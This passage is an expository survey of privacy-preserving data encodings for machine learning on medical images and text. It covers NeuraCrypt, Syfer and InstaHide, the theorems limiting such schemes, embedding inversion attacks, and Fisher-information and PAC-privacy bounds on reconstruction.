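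### Measuring how well the key is hidden

Much of the NeuraCrypt team returned to the argument in PEOPL, which uses the same image encoder. Esfahanizadeh and colleagues define a privacy score as the adversary's remaining uncertainty about the key, in bits, after seeing the encodings, the labels and a set of public X-rays. The score is one bit if two equally likely keys remain, and two bits if four remain.

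They prove that passing data through a second random encoder never lowers this score and can raise it. Suppose there are four records, A and B with the label "sick" and C and D with the label "healthy". One encoder tosses a coin to decide whether to swap A and B, and another does the same for C and D. Each alone leaves the adversary one bit of uncertainty, and together they leave two. This is the argument for stacking many random layers. But simply allowing more keys can help the adversary. If an extra key would give a sick patient an encoding that otherwise only healthy patients get, an adversary who sees that encoding with the label "sick" knows the key at once.

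Actual networks are far too large for the theorem's score to be calculated, so Esfahanizadeh and colleagues ran an attack that uses only public X-rays and the hospital's encodings. It adjusts a network until its encodings of the public X-rays have the same overall distribution as the hospital's encodings. They measured the attack's error on a scale where always guessing the average encoding scores 1. The attack scored 0.43 against a single-layer encoder, which is better than guessing the average, but 4.44 against the seven-layer network. They also tried to use the estimated key to detect a sensitive feature that the hospital had not published. The AUC was 0.86 against the single layer and 0.52, close to guessing, against the seven layers. By their analysis, an imperfect attack can only overstate the privacy score, so these results don't rule out that a better attack would succeed.

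PEOPL has a good answer to the absurd encoding. The adversary's uncertainty about the key is the sum of its uncertainty about the data and the uncertainty about the key that would remain if it knew the data. In the absurd encoding, all of the uncertainty is of the second kind, so the score is high even though the images are visible. For NeuraCrypt's encoder, the second kind is roughly zero, so an adversary who is unsure about the key must be about equally unsure about the data.

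To confirm this, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues had to break their own scheme. They gave an adversary the originals and the shuffled encodings. It identified 89% of the matches, then recovered a close approximation of the key. The same property that makes the score meaningful lets anyone with the originals recover the key. The researchers advise owners to remove any image that is already public from their data, but a hospital cannot do that for copies that patients, insurers or thieves hold. They say owners should not use PEOPL for sensitive data today.

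They also tested a version for text by classifying 4,916 text messages as spam or genuine. A random network reads each message word by word, starting from a secret state, and outputs a single list of 200 numbers, which the owner publishes. Two owners each held half of the messages. Training alone, they reached AUCs of 0.99 and 0.98 on the original messages and 0.89 and 0.90 on encoded ones. Training on their combined encodings, made with separate keys, gave an AUC of 0.87, lower than either owner had reached alone with encoded messages. Joint training had helped on X-rays but did not help on this small collection of text.

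### Training the encoder against an adversary

For owners whose records may overlap with public data, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues suggest *Syfer*, an earlier scheme from the same group (Yala, Quach and colleagues, 2022). Its designers assumed that the adversary holds every original, the condition that had defeated NeuraCrypt. They kept the random layers but put trained layers, called obfuscator layers, between them. The trained layers are public and the same for everyone, while each hospital draws its own random layers as its key. About half of the network's 12.9 million parameters are random.

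The trained layers learn from public X-rays. In each round, the training program draws a new key, encodes a batch of images with it, and has an adversary network try to match the encodings to the originals. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the originals from encodings made with one fixed key. The program then adjusts the trained layers so that the adversary does worse and the decoder does better. Both are possible because the adversary's encodings use a new key each round, while the decoder's always use the same one. A diagnostic model is like the decoder, since all the encodings it trains on come from a single key.

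The contest rewards encodings that someone with matched pairs of original and encoded data can reverse. Yala and colleagues show X-rays reconstructed by a decoder trained on such pairs, but their threat model excludes an adversary who has the pairs.

Syfer also hides the labels. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the hospital randomly chooses whether 1 means "sick" or "healthy", then translates the trained model's answers back. This works only if the dataset has as many sick patients as healthy ones, since otherwise the label frequencies could reveal which is which. A hospital with an unbalanced collection has to discard images until the numbers match. For consolidation, the researchers trained on 1,120 X-rays from a collection of 57,696 before filtering.

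### Counting the adversary's guesses

Yala and colleagues measure privacy by guesswork. The adversary ranks every possible pair of an original and an encoding from most to least likely, and its guesswork is the rank of the first correct pair. They chose this measure because an average such as PEOPL's bits of uncertainty can be high even when one patient is fully exposed, whereas guesswork is 1 if the adversary is certain about a single patient.

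Their example has two images, x₁ and x₂, and two encodings, z₁ and z₂. With probability 2/3 the key sends x₁ to z₁ and x₂ to z₂, and with probability 1/3 it does the opposite. The adversary knows these odds, so it puts (x₁, z₁) and (x₂, z₂) at the top of its list. If the more likely key is in use, the first guess is right. Otherwise, the first two fail and the third succeeds. The expected guesswork is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 5/3.

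An adversary who knows nothing and guesses the pairs in random order also needs 5/3 guesses on average. With n images, the average is (n² + 1)/(n + 1). A scheme that lets the adversary name the right key two times out of three therefore gets the same score as one that reveals nothing, because the list of guesses is fixed in advance. An adversary who learned that a guess had failed would move on to (x₁, z₂) at once and need only 4/3 guesses on average, compared with 3/2 if both keys were equally likely. Yala and colleagues discuss adversaries who revise their lists, but set them aside because they take a lot of computation to simulate and nobody would tell a real adversary which guesses were right.

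For 10,000 images, blind guessing gives a guesswork of about 9,999, but guesswork can be much higher if the adversary is confidently wrong. The table shows how several schemes fared on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, without labels, against one design of adversary network. The AUC is an average over four diagnoses.

| Encoding | Guesswork, 10,000 X-rays | AUC of diagnostic models |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw X-rays) | not applicable | 0.86 |
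| InstaHide (private images only) | 1.0 | not tested |
| DAUnTLeSS | 1.0 | not tested |
| Syfer's design with random layers only | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Syfer | 8,476 | 0.78 |
| Differentially private noise, small | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| Differentially private noise, large | 1,379 | 0.53 |

DAUnTLeSS, by Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas, also encodes data with random networks. Its proof of strong privacy assumes that the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, which X-rays do not. In this test it applied one random layer to each patch, and the adversary's first guess was always right. Yala and colleagues had blamed ReLU for NeuraCrypt's failure, but replacing it was evidently not enough, because the version of Syfer with only random layers used a different step in its place and did little better than DAUnTLeSS.

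The headline figure for Syfer, 8,411, comes from another design of adversary network, and a third reached 10,070. All three are compatible with blind guessing, though the margins of error are wide, from 5,219 to 12,033 for the headline figure. The differentially private method in the table adds random noise to a compressed version of each image. Enough noise to raise the guesswork above 1,000 left diagnostic models barely better than chance. The comparison is not quite like for like, because a differential privacy guarantee holds against every possible adversary, while Syfer's figures apply only to those its designers built.

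Syfer's privacy is less certain when labels are published too. When the hospital published raw labels with Syfer's encodings, guesswork fell to between 36 and 80, depending on the diagnosis. With the coin-toss labels, it was 1,697 for consolidation, 3,617 for edema (fluid in the lungs), 9,834 for an enlarged heart and 13,189 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). The low figure for consolidation may only reflect a small dataset, since blind guessing on 1,120 X-rays would take about 1,119 guesses. But on a separate measure of matching, where 0.5 is chance, the adversary scored 0.55 for consolidation. That edge over chance is small, but the break of NeuraCrypt also began with a small edge.

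These adversaries were competent, since they broke three other encodings in the table almost at once. But Syfer's trained layers had been optimized against this kind of network. Yala and colleagues say that more powerful models may succeed and that results on one hospital's X-rays may not hold for other data. Nobody appears to have published an attack on Syfer.

### What Syfer costs in data

Owners with little data lose more by using Syfer than its drop in AUC from 0.86 to 0.78 suggests. Yala and colleagues trained diagnostic models on fractions of the MIMIC-CXR training set, from a half down to one thirty-second, and found that a model trained on raw X-rays needed only a thirty-second of the images to match one trained on Syfer encodings of the full set. On these figures, a hospital would do as well training alone on its raw X-rays as training on encodings of 32 times as many. Scans from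 other hospitals would add variety, but most owners want to train jointly because they have too few records, and Syfer would cancel most of the benefit of having more.

Joint training might not work with Syfer. NeuraCrypt's models could combine encodings from different keys because every hospital's labels meant the same thing. With Syfer, each hospital assigns its label codes at random, so a 1 may mean "sick" at one and "healthy" at another. The researchers tested Syfer with one hospital's data under one key at a time.

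## Can any encoding be both useful and fully private?

In the 2020 paper that broke InstaHide, Carlini and colleagues proved that an encoding from which a model can learn something useful cannot hide the data as completely as encryption does. This result is more general than the failures of InstaHide and NeuraCrypt, which came from features of their own designs and don't rule out a better design. How much must leak depends on what the encoding is for, and using a secret key can avoid some of the proof's assumptions. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues added a theorem about secret keys, aimed at NeuraCrypt.

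### The standard that encryption meets

The theorems treat the distinguishing attack as a game in which the adversary chooses two X-rays that have the same label and the owner picks one of them at random. In one version, the owner adds that X-ray to a dataset and publishes an encoding of the whole dataset. In the other, the owner encodes only that X-ray. An encoding is fully private if no adversary with a realistic amount of computing power can guess which X-ray the owner picked noticeably better than chance.

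Cryptographers judge ordinary encryption by almost the same game. The adversary names two messages, receives the encryption of one, and must guess which. It may ask for encryptions of any other messages under the same key. The two messages must have the same length, just as the two X-rays must share a label, because encryption does not hide length. The adversary's advantage over random guessing must shrink faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key length, so a longer key quickly makes that advantage negligible.

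In the game, both X-rays have the same diagnosis and both show ribs, so the adversary can win only by learning something more specific. The game therefore already accounts for the objection that this standard is too strict for medical images. Yala and colleagues argue that a hospital does not need to hide that it has chest X-rays or what the diagnoses are, and Esfahanizadeh and colleagues add that everyone knows the images show 24 ribs. The standard is also easier for the owner to meet than differential privacy, which has to protect records even when their labels differ.

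Encryption keeps data private by leaving no usable patterns, so models cannot learn from it either. *Conformal Prediction for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) reports a test on MNIST's handwritten digits, encrypted with the standard cipher AES. With a new key for every image, a network classified 9.56% of test images correctly, about the 10% expected from random guessing. With the same key and starting value for all images, it reached 36.88%. Reusing the starting value is a known mistake, because images that begin with the same pixels then also begin alike when encrypted. The network probably learned from these repetitions, and an adversary could use them too.

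### What "advantage" means in the theorems

One of Carlini and colleagues' theorems allows an advantage of almost 0.99, but an advantage is a success rate minus one half, so it cannot exceed 0.5. An informal version of the theorem describes the 0.99 as "over the trivial bound of 1/2", which would mean a success rate of 149%.

The proofs use a different measure, the gap between how often the adversary answers "the first X-ray" when that is right and how often it gives the same answer when that is wrong. This gap can be as large as 1. Suppose the adversary says "first" in 80% of the rounds in which the owner picked the first X-ray and in 30% of the others. The gap is 0.5, and the adversary is right 80% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, or 75% overall. Its success rate is therefore one half plus half the gap. The theorems hold if their bounds are read as gaps, and the success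 rates below are calculated that way.

### What a whole dataset must give away

The most general theorem covers any method of encoding a dataset, including methods that mix records together. It assumes that the labels follow a yes-or-no rule that splits the records in half, and that the encoder learns about the rule only from the data. A model trained on the encodings must label unencoded records correctly at least 51% of the time, whether the labels follow the rule or its reverse. At least one other rule must also split the records in half. For a dataset of n records, the adversary's gap is then at least (0.99 − 2δ)/3n, where δ is the chance that the trained model falls short of 51% accuracy.

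The proof starts from two datasets that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the rule labels patients over 60 as 1 and everyone else as 0. One dataset has these labels, and the other has them all reversed. The adversary trains a model on the published encoding and tests it on patients whose ages it knows. If the model labels the older patients 1, the owner encoded the first dataset. The adversary has not yet won the game, because the two candidates must have the same label under a single rule. The proof therefore uses a second rule, such as whether the heart is enlarged, to get from one dataset to the other in steps.

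| Dataset | Patients labeled 1 | Patients labeled 0 | Rules that fit the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | over 60 | 60 or under | age |
| B | over 60, enlarged heart | 60 or under, normal heart | age and heart |
| C | 60 or under, enlarged heart | over 60, normal heart | heart and reversed age |
| D | 60 or under | over 60 | reversed age |

Each dataset shares a rule with the next one. The adversary can tell A from D with a gap of about 0.99, so at least one of the three steps from A to D must contribute at least a third of that gap. Within that step, the proof replaces the n records one at a time, each with another that has the same label. At least one replacement must contribute at least 1/n of the step's share, and that replacement is a round of the game.

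If training almost never fails, an adversary facing 100 records is right at least 50.165% of the time, or about one extra correct answer in 600 rounds. With 10,000 records, it is one in 60,000. (The published proof tests the model on 1,000 records, which is too few to tell 51% accuracy from 49% so reliably. About 17,000 would be enough, and an adversary who knows the rule can label as many as it needs.)

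An edge of this size would disqualify an encryption method, but it matters little to a patient. It is only a minimum, though, and the schemes that researchers broke leaked far more. A trusted third party that released a useful model would face the same minimum, because Carlini and colleagues define an encoding so broadly that training a model privately and publishing only the model would count. The only way to avoid this minimum is to learn nothing from the data. For example, if only one rule is possible, the training program can ignore the records and output that rule.

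### Encodings that serve many tasks

Full privacy looks much less achievable for an encoding that handles each record separately and can be used for many different tasks. The adversary can encode records of its own and train, say, 100 models on the encodings, each to answer a different yes-or-no question. It then picks two X-rays for which it knows all 100 answers, receives the encoding of one, and runs the models on it. If the models' answers mostly fit the first X-ray, it guesses that the first was encoded, and otherwise the second.

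Suppose the questions are independent and each splits the patients in half. A random X-ray will then differ from any fixed list of 100 answers in about 50 places, and in at least 38 places 99% of the time. The theorem puts the gap at 0.99 − e/0.38 or more, where e is the models' average error rate on encodings. The adversary therefore wins at least 99.5% of rounds if the models are perfect, 93% if they are wrong 5% of the time, and 73% if they are wrong 20% of the time. These estimates are cautious because the proof allows for the models making all their mistakes on the same few X-rays. If the mistakes were independent, the adversary would be almost certain to win even against models with a 20% error rate.

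The attack still works when an encoding blends two private images. A model can then be right about either image's label only about 75% of the time, since the other image has the opposite label half the time, but the adversary wins at least two thirds of rounds. According to Carlini and colleagues, the theorem explains why a network can learn to recognise that two InstaHide encodings share an image.

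The theorem requires at least seven such questions, because with fewer, an unrelated X-ray would match all the answers by chance more than 1% of the time. NeuraCrypt's tests covered only five conditions, which were neither independent nor evenly split. But an adversary can choose other questions, such as the patient's sex or age, if the encoding preserves the answers. An encoding built without knowledge of the task probably does.

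### Encodings made for one task

An owner could try to avoid this attack by making an encoding that is useful for only one diagnosis. In the extreme case, the encoder replaces each X-ray with the word "pneumonia" or "healthy". This reveals nothing beyond the label, and a model trained on it would be perfectly accurate. But anyone who could build such an encoder could already diagnose pneumonia perfectly. The theorem for single tasks generalises this example to any useful encoding, which either lets the adversary win the game noticeably often or makes it possible to build a nearly perfect classifier.

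Suppose a model labels 80% of encodings correctly, for sick and healthy patients alike. If the encoder makes random choices, anyone who can run it can encode the same X-ray thousands of times and take a majority vote of the model's labels. If the vote is right for nearly every X-ray, the encoder and the model together are a nearly perfect classifier. Otherwise, the model must get a fair number of X-rays wrong about half the time or more. The adversary finds one of these and pairs it with an X-ray that has the same label and that the model gets right about 80% of the time. If the model correctly labels an encoding of one of the two, the encoding more likely came from the second X-ray.

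The gap in this case is at least ½ − e − τ, where e is again the error rate on encodings and τ is the error tolerated in the nearly perfect classifier. With e at 20% and τ at 5%, either the adversary wins at least 62.5% of rounds or the vote gives a 95% accurate classifier. The proof's formula calls for about 24,000 encodings per X-ray, which is slow but feasible.

If no method can do a task with 95% accuracy, an encoding that leaks nothing can support at most 55% accuracy on encoded records, hardly better than tossing a coin. Reading chest X-rays may well be such a task, since models trained on raw images in the NeuraCrypt and Syfer tests were far from perfect.

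Both this attack and the 100-question attack require the adversary to make its own encodings. The adversary can do this with InstaHide because the scheme draws a new key for every encoding and anyone can run it.

### One message per owner

Encodings cannot give the physical privacy of secure multi-party computation, because an aggregator can always train again with a made-up dataset. Halevi, Lindell and Pinkas studied the same problem for general computations in *Secure Computation on the Web* (2011). They wanted people to be able to compute something together without all being online at once, as when a university department votes on tenure.

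Suppose two hospitals want to compute f(x₁, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are their data. The first hospital sends a single message and goes offline. It doesn't know what the second hospital will send, so its message must work with any x₂. Whoever holds the message can therefore make up values of x₂ and compute f(x₁, x₂) for each of them. Halevi and colleagues call f with x₁ fixed the residual function. If f is an average, a single made-up value reveals x₁. For example, someone who enters 10 and gets an average of 25 learns that the first hospital's number was 40. When f trains a model, the made-up x₂ is a dataset instead of a number.

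Better encryption would not help, because the adversary does only what the second hospital must be able to do. Halevi and colleagues point out that even fully homomorphic encryption does not solve the problem. One remedy is for the first hospital to finish its part only after the second has committed to its data. Another is to give each participant a secret key that is required for its part of the calculation, so that the server can't do the missing participants' parts itself.

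The second remedy, which Halevi and colleagues adopted, still lets the last participants try different inputs if they collude with the server. In a majority vote among five people, a dishonest fifth voter and the server can learn whether the first four were evenly split. The protocol also needs every participant's public key from the start, so it does not suit a one-time deposit for unknown developers.

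### What a secret key changes

NeuraCrypt encodes a hospital's whole dataset with one secret key, so the theorems of 2020 don't apply to it. An adversary without the key can't encode its own X-rays in the same way. It also can't test the trained model on ordinary X-rays, because the model only works on encodings.

Carlini and colleagues therefore adapted the game in their 2021 paper. In one version, which is easier for the data owner, the adversary chooses two records and sees only the encoding of one of them, made with a secret key. In a harder version, the adversary may also request encodings of any other records under the same key, as in the test for encryption. They note that their earlier distinguishing attacks still work in the harder version.

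A scheme can pass the easier version and still leak information about the private data. Suppose the key is a random list of pixels to invert, and the owner uses it for every black-and-white image. The scheme passes because a single encoding looks like noise and reveals nothing about the original. A model can learn from the encodings because the same pixels are inverted every time. But anyone with two encodings can compare them and see exactly where the originals differ.

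NeuraCrypt's ideal encoding, which its random network is supposed to approximate, passes even the harder version. Yala and colleagues imagine a list of all possible X-rays, grouped by diagnosis. The key shuffles each group at random, so it replaces every X-ray with one that has the same diagnosis. Suppose there are only five possible X-rays, of which 1 and 2 are sick and 3, 4 and 5 are healthy, which gives 2 × 6 = 12 possible keys. If a hospital holds X-rays 2, 3 and 4 and publishes 1, 4 and 5, the adversary learns only that the hospital has one sick patient and two healthy ones, which the labels reveal anyway. The chance that X-ray 4 is in the dataset remains two in three. Seeing the encodings of other X-rays doesn't help either, because even when only the two candidates in the game are left, each is equally likely to have produced either remaining encoding.

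Using fewer keys can expose a patient completely. In an example in the NeuraCrypt paper with the same five X-rays, the adversary can narrow the keys down to three. The hospital's originals would then be 2, 3 and 4, or 2, 4 and 5, or 1, 4 and 5. The adversary doesn't know which, but X-ray 4 is in all three sets, so it must be one of the originals.

To use the ideal encoding, a hospital would need to know the diagnosis for every possible X-ray. Yala and colleagues acknowledge that no data owner can do this and treat the ideal as a guide for designing real encoders. Carlini and colleagues proved that the same difficulty applies to any encoder that shares two properties with the ideal. First, over all possible keys, records with the same label have the same distribution of encodings. Second, each encoding keeps its original label when treated as an ordinary record. If a training method does even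 slightly better than chance on such encodings, anyone who can run the encoder can build a nearly perfect classifier from only two labeled examples.

To do so, they take one X-ray from a sick patient and one from a healthy patient, and encode each many times with a new key each time. Any sick patient's X-ray would produce the same range of encodings, so these encodings are as good for training as encodings of thousands of different patients' X-rays. They train a model on them, and to diagnose a new X-ray, they encode it with many keys and take the majority of the model's answers. If the model is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. The encoder must therefore already distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, and a hospital that could build it would have no reason to train a model. Carlini and colleagues say that a similar result holds for encoders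 that have the two properties only approximately.

### Does this rule out neural encoders?

Carlini and colleagues cited this theorem when the NeuraCrypt team asked for a proof against neural encoders. The team did not accept that it settles the matter. They point out that they had shown only that a perfect encoding exists, and there may be others. They had also never claimed that their theory covered their actual network. Carlini and colleagues think the ideal encoding is the only scheme that satisfies the NeuraCrypt paper's definition of privacy, so a theorem about its approximations is enough.

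NeuraCrypt correctly argues that the theorem applies only if encodings keep their labels when treated as ordinary records. Its own encodings are lists of numbers that only a model trained on data encoded with the same key can use, so the theorem does not rule out a private encoder of this kind.

The 2020 results cover neural encoders if the adversary can get encodings of records it chooses. It can then train its 100 models on those encodings, whatever kind of encoder produced them. A hospital is unlikely to encode thousands of scans on request, so most real adversaries are less powerful. The theorems of 2020 and 2021 don't settle whether a keyed encoder can withstand an adversary who has only the published encodings and other people's X-rays.

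*Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding* (Xiao, Suh and Devadas, 2024) examines schemes meant to hide both the data and the secret encoding function, such as NeuraCrypt. It proves that no non-trivial transformation that allows effective learning can offer cryptographic security in the worst case. This goes some way towards the proof that the NeuraCrypt team had asked for. A scheme could still protect typical data, but someone would have to prove that a hospital's data are typical.

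### Distinguishing is not reconstruction

An adversary who wins the game may not be able to recover an image. Suppose an owner publishes only the average brightness of each X-ray. The adversary can win every round by naming one bright X-ray and one dark one, but nobody can reconstruct either image from a single number. Carlini and colleagues state that their theorems do not rule out protection against reconstruction. To prove such protection impossible, they would first have to define how close a copy must be to the original to count as a reconstruction.

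Some owners might accept an encoding that lets an adversary tell two scans apart but not recover either. They would still need evidence that recovery is impossible, and the only evidence offered for InstaHide and NeuraCrypt was that attempted attacks had failed. Xiao and colleagues show that adding noise to encodings based on masking, mixing or shuffling can provably limit what an adversary can infer, though the guarantee is weaker than that of encryption. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023) look for limits on reconstruction itself in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*.

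## Can an encoding be shown to resist reconstruction?

The theorems of Carlini and colleagues leave open whether an encoding that fails against distinguishing attacks can still prevent reconstruction. A proof that it can must specify what the adversary knows beforehand and how close a copy must be to count as a reconstruction. An adversary who already has a patient's X-ray, for example, can reproduce it without using the encoding at all. Researchers therefore try to limit how much an encoding adds to what an adversary could guess without it.

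### The same idea under other names

Several common techniques depend on the same hope as InstaHide and NeuraCrypt, that the original data can't be reconstructed from its encoding. In split learning, a hospital runs the first few layers of a neural network on its own computers and sends their output to a server, which trains the remaining layers. Split inference divides a trained model in the same way. In vertical federated learning, the owners hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a hospital might. Each owner turns its part into a list of numbers, and a shared model learns from the combined lists. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) treats all of these and "learnable encryption" as forms of encoding.

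The same question applies to text embeddings, such as the BERT vectors in TextHide. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Many search tools store embeddings of documents, and some companies treat the embeddings as less sensitive than the documents.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested reconstruction on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of "Patient reports chest pain after starting the new blood thinner." From the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. The attack adapts an earlier method, vec2text. According to *ctELM* (2026), vec2text uses one network to draft the text and another to repeatedly compare the draft's embedding with the target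 and edit the draft to bring the two closer.

These figures come from one attack on 800 texts in each category. A clinical note is much longer than 80 characters, and longer texts are probably harder to recover exactly. But an attack that gets two words wrong fails the exact-match test and may still reveal the diagnosis. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often that happens.

An adversary needs some way to learn how the embedding model behaves. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every published attack of this kind requires either access to the model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Access is easy to get when the model is a commercial service. Zero2Text (2026) needs no leaked pairs. It has a language model propose sentences, sends them to the embedding service, and uses the returned embeddings to bring its guesses closer to the original sentence. A secret encoder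 would block this attack, but the owner would then depend on the key again.

### How noise limits reconstruction

Maeng and colleagues add fresh random noise to each encoding, which gives a guarantee that holds even if everyone knows the encoder. They measure the leak using Fisher information, a quantity from statistics.

Suppose a hospital doubles a patient's age, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10, and publishes the result. Halving the published number gives the age with a typical error of 5 years, or an average squared error of 25. Fisher information measures how strongly the published number responds to the age, relative to the noise. Here it is 2²/10² = 0.04. The Cramér–Rao bound implies that no unbiased method, meaning one whose errors average to zero for every possible age, can have an average squared error below 1/0.04 = 25.

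Real adversaries are biased, which helps them. Suppose the adversary knows that the clinic's patients are 70 years old on average, with a standard deviation of 3. It can ignore the published number and guess 70 every time, for an average squared error of only 9. Maeng and colleagues therefore count prior knowledge as information too. If the ages follow a bell curve, the prior knowledge adds 1/3² ≈ 0.11 to the 0.04 from the encoding, for a total of 0.15. No method can then get its average squared error below 1/0.15, or about 6.6, so the adversary's typical error is at least 2.6 years, compared with 3 years before it saw the encoding.

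For a record with d values, such as the pixels of an image, the bound is:

average squared error per value ≥ d / (E[Tr I(x)] + Tr S)

I(x) is a d-by-d table of the Fisher information that the encoding gives about record x. Tr sums the table's diagonal to give the total information, and E is the average over all records. S is the corresponding table for the adversary's prior knowledge.

For the formula to apply to most neural encoders, the owner must replace non-smooth functions such as ReLU with smooth ones and add noise with standard deviation σ to the output. Then I(x) = JᵀJ/σ², where J lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The owner can compute this for any given image.

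The guarantee holds without a key and regardless of the adversary's computing power, but only if the owner encodes each record once. Information from separately noised encodings adds up, so 100 encodings of the same X-ray would reveal 100 times as much as one. Repeated encoding also made InstaHide breakable.

### What the noise costs

Maeng and colleagues trained an image classifier on noisy encodings of CIFAR-10 photographs. Their encoder was the first part of a network they had already trained on similar public photographs from CIFAR-100. They used the bound that ignores prior knowledge to set the noise, so that an unbiased adversary's average squared error would be at least 10 in some tests and 100 in others. Even an error of 10 is far larger than the spread of the pixel values, so such an adversary would do better to ignore the encoding.

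At 10 the classifier labeled 80.2% of test images correctly, and at 100 it labeled 70.3% correctly, compared with 92.7% for the same type of network on the original photographs. When the researchers trained the encoder on a held-out fifth of CIFAR-10 itself, the figures rose to 82.0% and 78.7%. InstaHide lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about five points, but it had no bound on reconstruction.

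A model can learn from such noisy encodings because the encoder can concentrate the remaining information on the few features that separate cats from lorries. The noise limits the average information per value, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at a bound of 10 the total is still about 307. Maeng and colleagues encouraged this concentration by making the encoder's output much smaller and training it to keep its signal strong relative to the noise. In split inference with the network cut after its first layer, these and related measures raised accuracy from 10.7%, about the level of guessing, to 74.4%.

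### Counting each direction separately

The concentration of information also shows why the bound can be far too low. Hwang and colleagues use the same ingredients in a different order:

average squared error per value ≥ (1/d) · Tr((E[I(x)] + S)⁻¹)

The exponent −1 means the inverse of the whole table. The 2023 formula adds the information and then inverts the total, whereas the new one inverts the information in each direction and then averages the results.

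Suppose a record has two values and the adversary has no prior knowledge, so S = 0. The encoding carries information of 1 about one value and 99 about the other. The older bound is 2/(1 + 99) = 0.02. The newer bound is ½ × (1/1 + 1/99), or about 0.505, 25 times higher. The newer bound is right here because the lowest average squared error an adversary can achieve is 1 on one value and about 0.01 on the other. If the encoding carried information of 50 about each value, both bounds would be 0.02. The newer bound is never lower than the older one.

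A higher bound does not always mean better privacy for the patient, however. In this example the adversary knows one of the two values to within about 0.1, and the average of 0.505 does not show this. If that value is the size of a tumour and the other is the brightness of the background, the encoding has leaked the one that matters. Both bounds also average over records, so an unusual record can be easier to reconstruct than the bound suggests. Maeng and colleagues recommend calculating the leak for each record separately and taking more care with those that leak more.

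Hwang and colleagues also have a version for encoders that add no noise, where the older bound is always zero. The new bound depends on what the encoder throws away. Suppose an image has two unrelated pixels, each with a variance of 0.04, and the encoder publishes only their sum. The adversary knows the sum exactly but has to guess the difference, so the bound is 0.02 per pixel, half of what it would be if the encoder published nothing. If the encoder throws nothing away, the bound is zero. It would almost certainly be zero for an encoder like NeuraCrypt's, which turns every pixel into eight numbers. A bound of zero means that this method offers no guarantee once an adversary has the key, but it does not prove that someone can reverse the encoder.

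### What the bounds assume

The proofs require the probability of a record to change smoothly as its values change. Images don't meet this condition. In MNIST's pictures of handwritten digits, for example, the background is exactly black. Both teams therefore add faint noise to every image first, and the bounds apply to the noisy images.

They also need a value for S, but nobody knows exactly how much an adversary could know about photographs in general, so both teams estimate it with neural networks trained on the images. If the estimate is too low, the calculated bound is too high, and an adversary can beat it. This happened in one of the tests by Maeng and colleagues. With noise of 0.25 added to the CIFAR-10 images, the bound held against every attack they tried, but with noise of 0.01 an attack beat it. The bound is proven for the age example and for synthetic data with a known bell curve,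 but for real images it depends on the estimate of S.

Hwang and colleagues got a better estimate from diffusion models, image generators that learn by removing noise. They tested their bounds on artificial random data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with simple and neural encoders. At the settings they recommend, no attack reconstructed the data more accurately than the bounds allow. For encoders without noise, one of those settings is a cutoff below which faint traces of information are treated as zero. Attacks beat the bound when the cutoff was one hundredth of the strongest direction, but not when it was one ten-thousandth. With no cutoff, the bound held but was very loose. They chose the recommended value by seeing which attacks succeeded, so it is closer to a well-tested rule of thumb than to a proof.

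None of these images was larger than 32 by 32 pixels, and none was medical.

### Small errors and real leaks

Squared pixel error is convenient for proofs, but it is a poor measure of a patient's loss of privacy. Hwang and colleagues averaged all the MNIST images of each digit. For digits such as 0, 1 and 7, the average looks much like any individual example, so an adversary who knows only the label can produce a close copy. Any useful encoding has to preserve the label, which amounts to 3.3 bits of information. They conclude that nobody can fully prevent reconstruction on MNIST while keeping a classifier accurate, and that a paper claiming otherwise probably used a weak attack. Averaging doesn't work for CIFAR-10, since the average of all the cat photographs doesn't look like any particular cat.

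Chest X-rays are probably somewhere between the two. They all show the same anatomy from the same angle, so a typical X-ray may match anyone's fairly closely, pixel by pixel, without revealing anything about the person. The opposite mistake, treating a large average error as evidence of privacy, is more dangerous. A small shadow on the lung covers few pixels, so a reconstruction that shows it can give away the diagnosis even if the rest of the image is badly wrong.

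Hwang and colleagues offer two partial remedies. The first is a bound on a different measure of similarity, LPIPS, which compares the features that a vision network finds in two images and is closer to human judgment. This bound held in their tests but was loose and hardly changed as encoders became more private. The second measures how far the encoding lowers the original bound, by dividing the bound that would hold if the encoding revealed nothing by the actual bound and taking the natural logarithm. The two-pixel encoder scores ln(0.04/0.02), about 0.69, and a perfectly private one scores 0. CIFAR-10 images were not recognisable at scores below about 0.01, but some digits were still readable at 0.005, so an owner would have to find the safe level for its own kind of data by experiment.

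The bounds are more useful when each value in the data is meaningful by itself. A hospital that publishes encoded heights or weights can read the minimum reconstruction error in centimetres or kilograms and decide whether it is large enough. The bounds do not cover attacks that infer a single property, such as a patient's sex, without reconstructing the record.

### PAC privacy

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) lets the owner define a successful attack by choosing a test that an adversary's answer either passes or fails, such as whether it gets a salary right to within 1,000 dollars or names a patient whose record is in the dataset. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. The owner draws the data at random from some distribution, runs its computation and publishes the output. The adversary knows the distribution and the computation and has unlimited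 computing power. The scheme is private if no adversary can pass the test with more than a stated probability.

The guarantee compares the adversary's chance of success before it sees the output, p₀, with its chance afterwards, p:

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the output reveals about the data on average. Suppose an adversary who knows the general pattern of salaries could guess one to within 1,000 dollars 10% of the time without seeing the output. If the mutual information is 0.02, seeing the output can raise that chance to at most 16.5%. The mutual information also limits the adversary's success on any other test the owner might choose, with a maximum that depends on the starting chance for that test.

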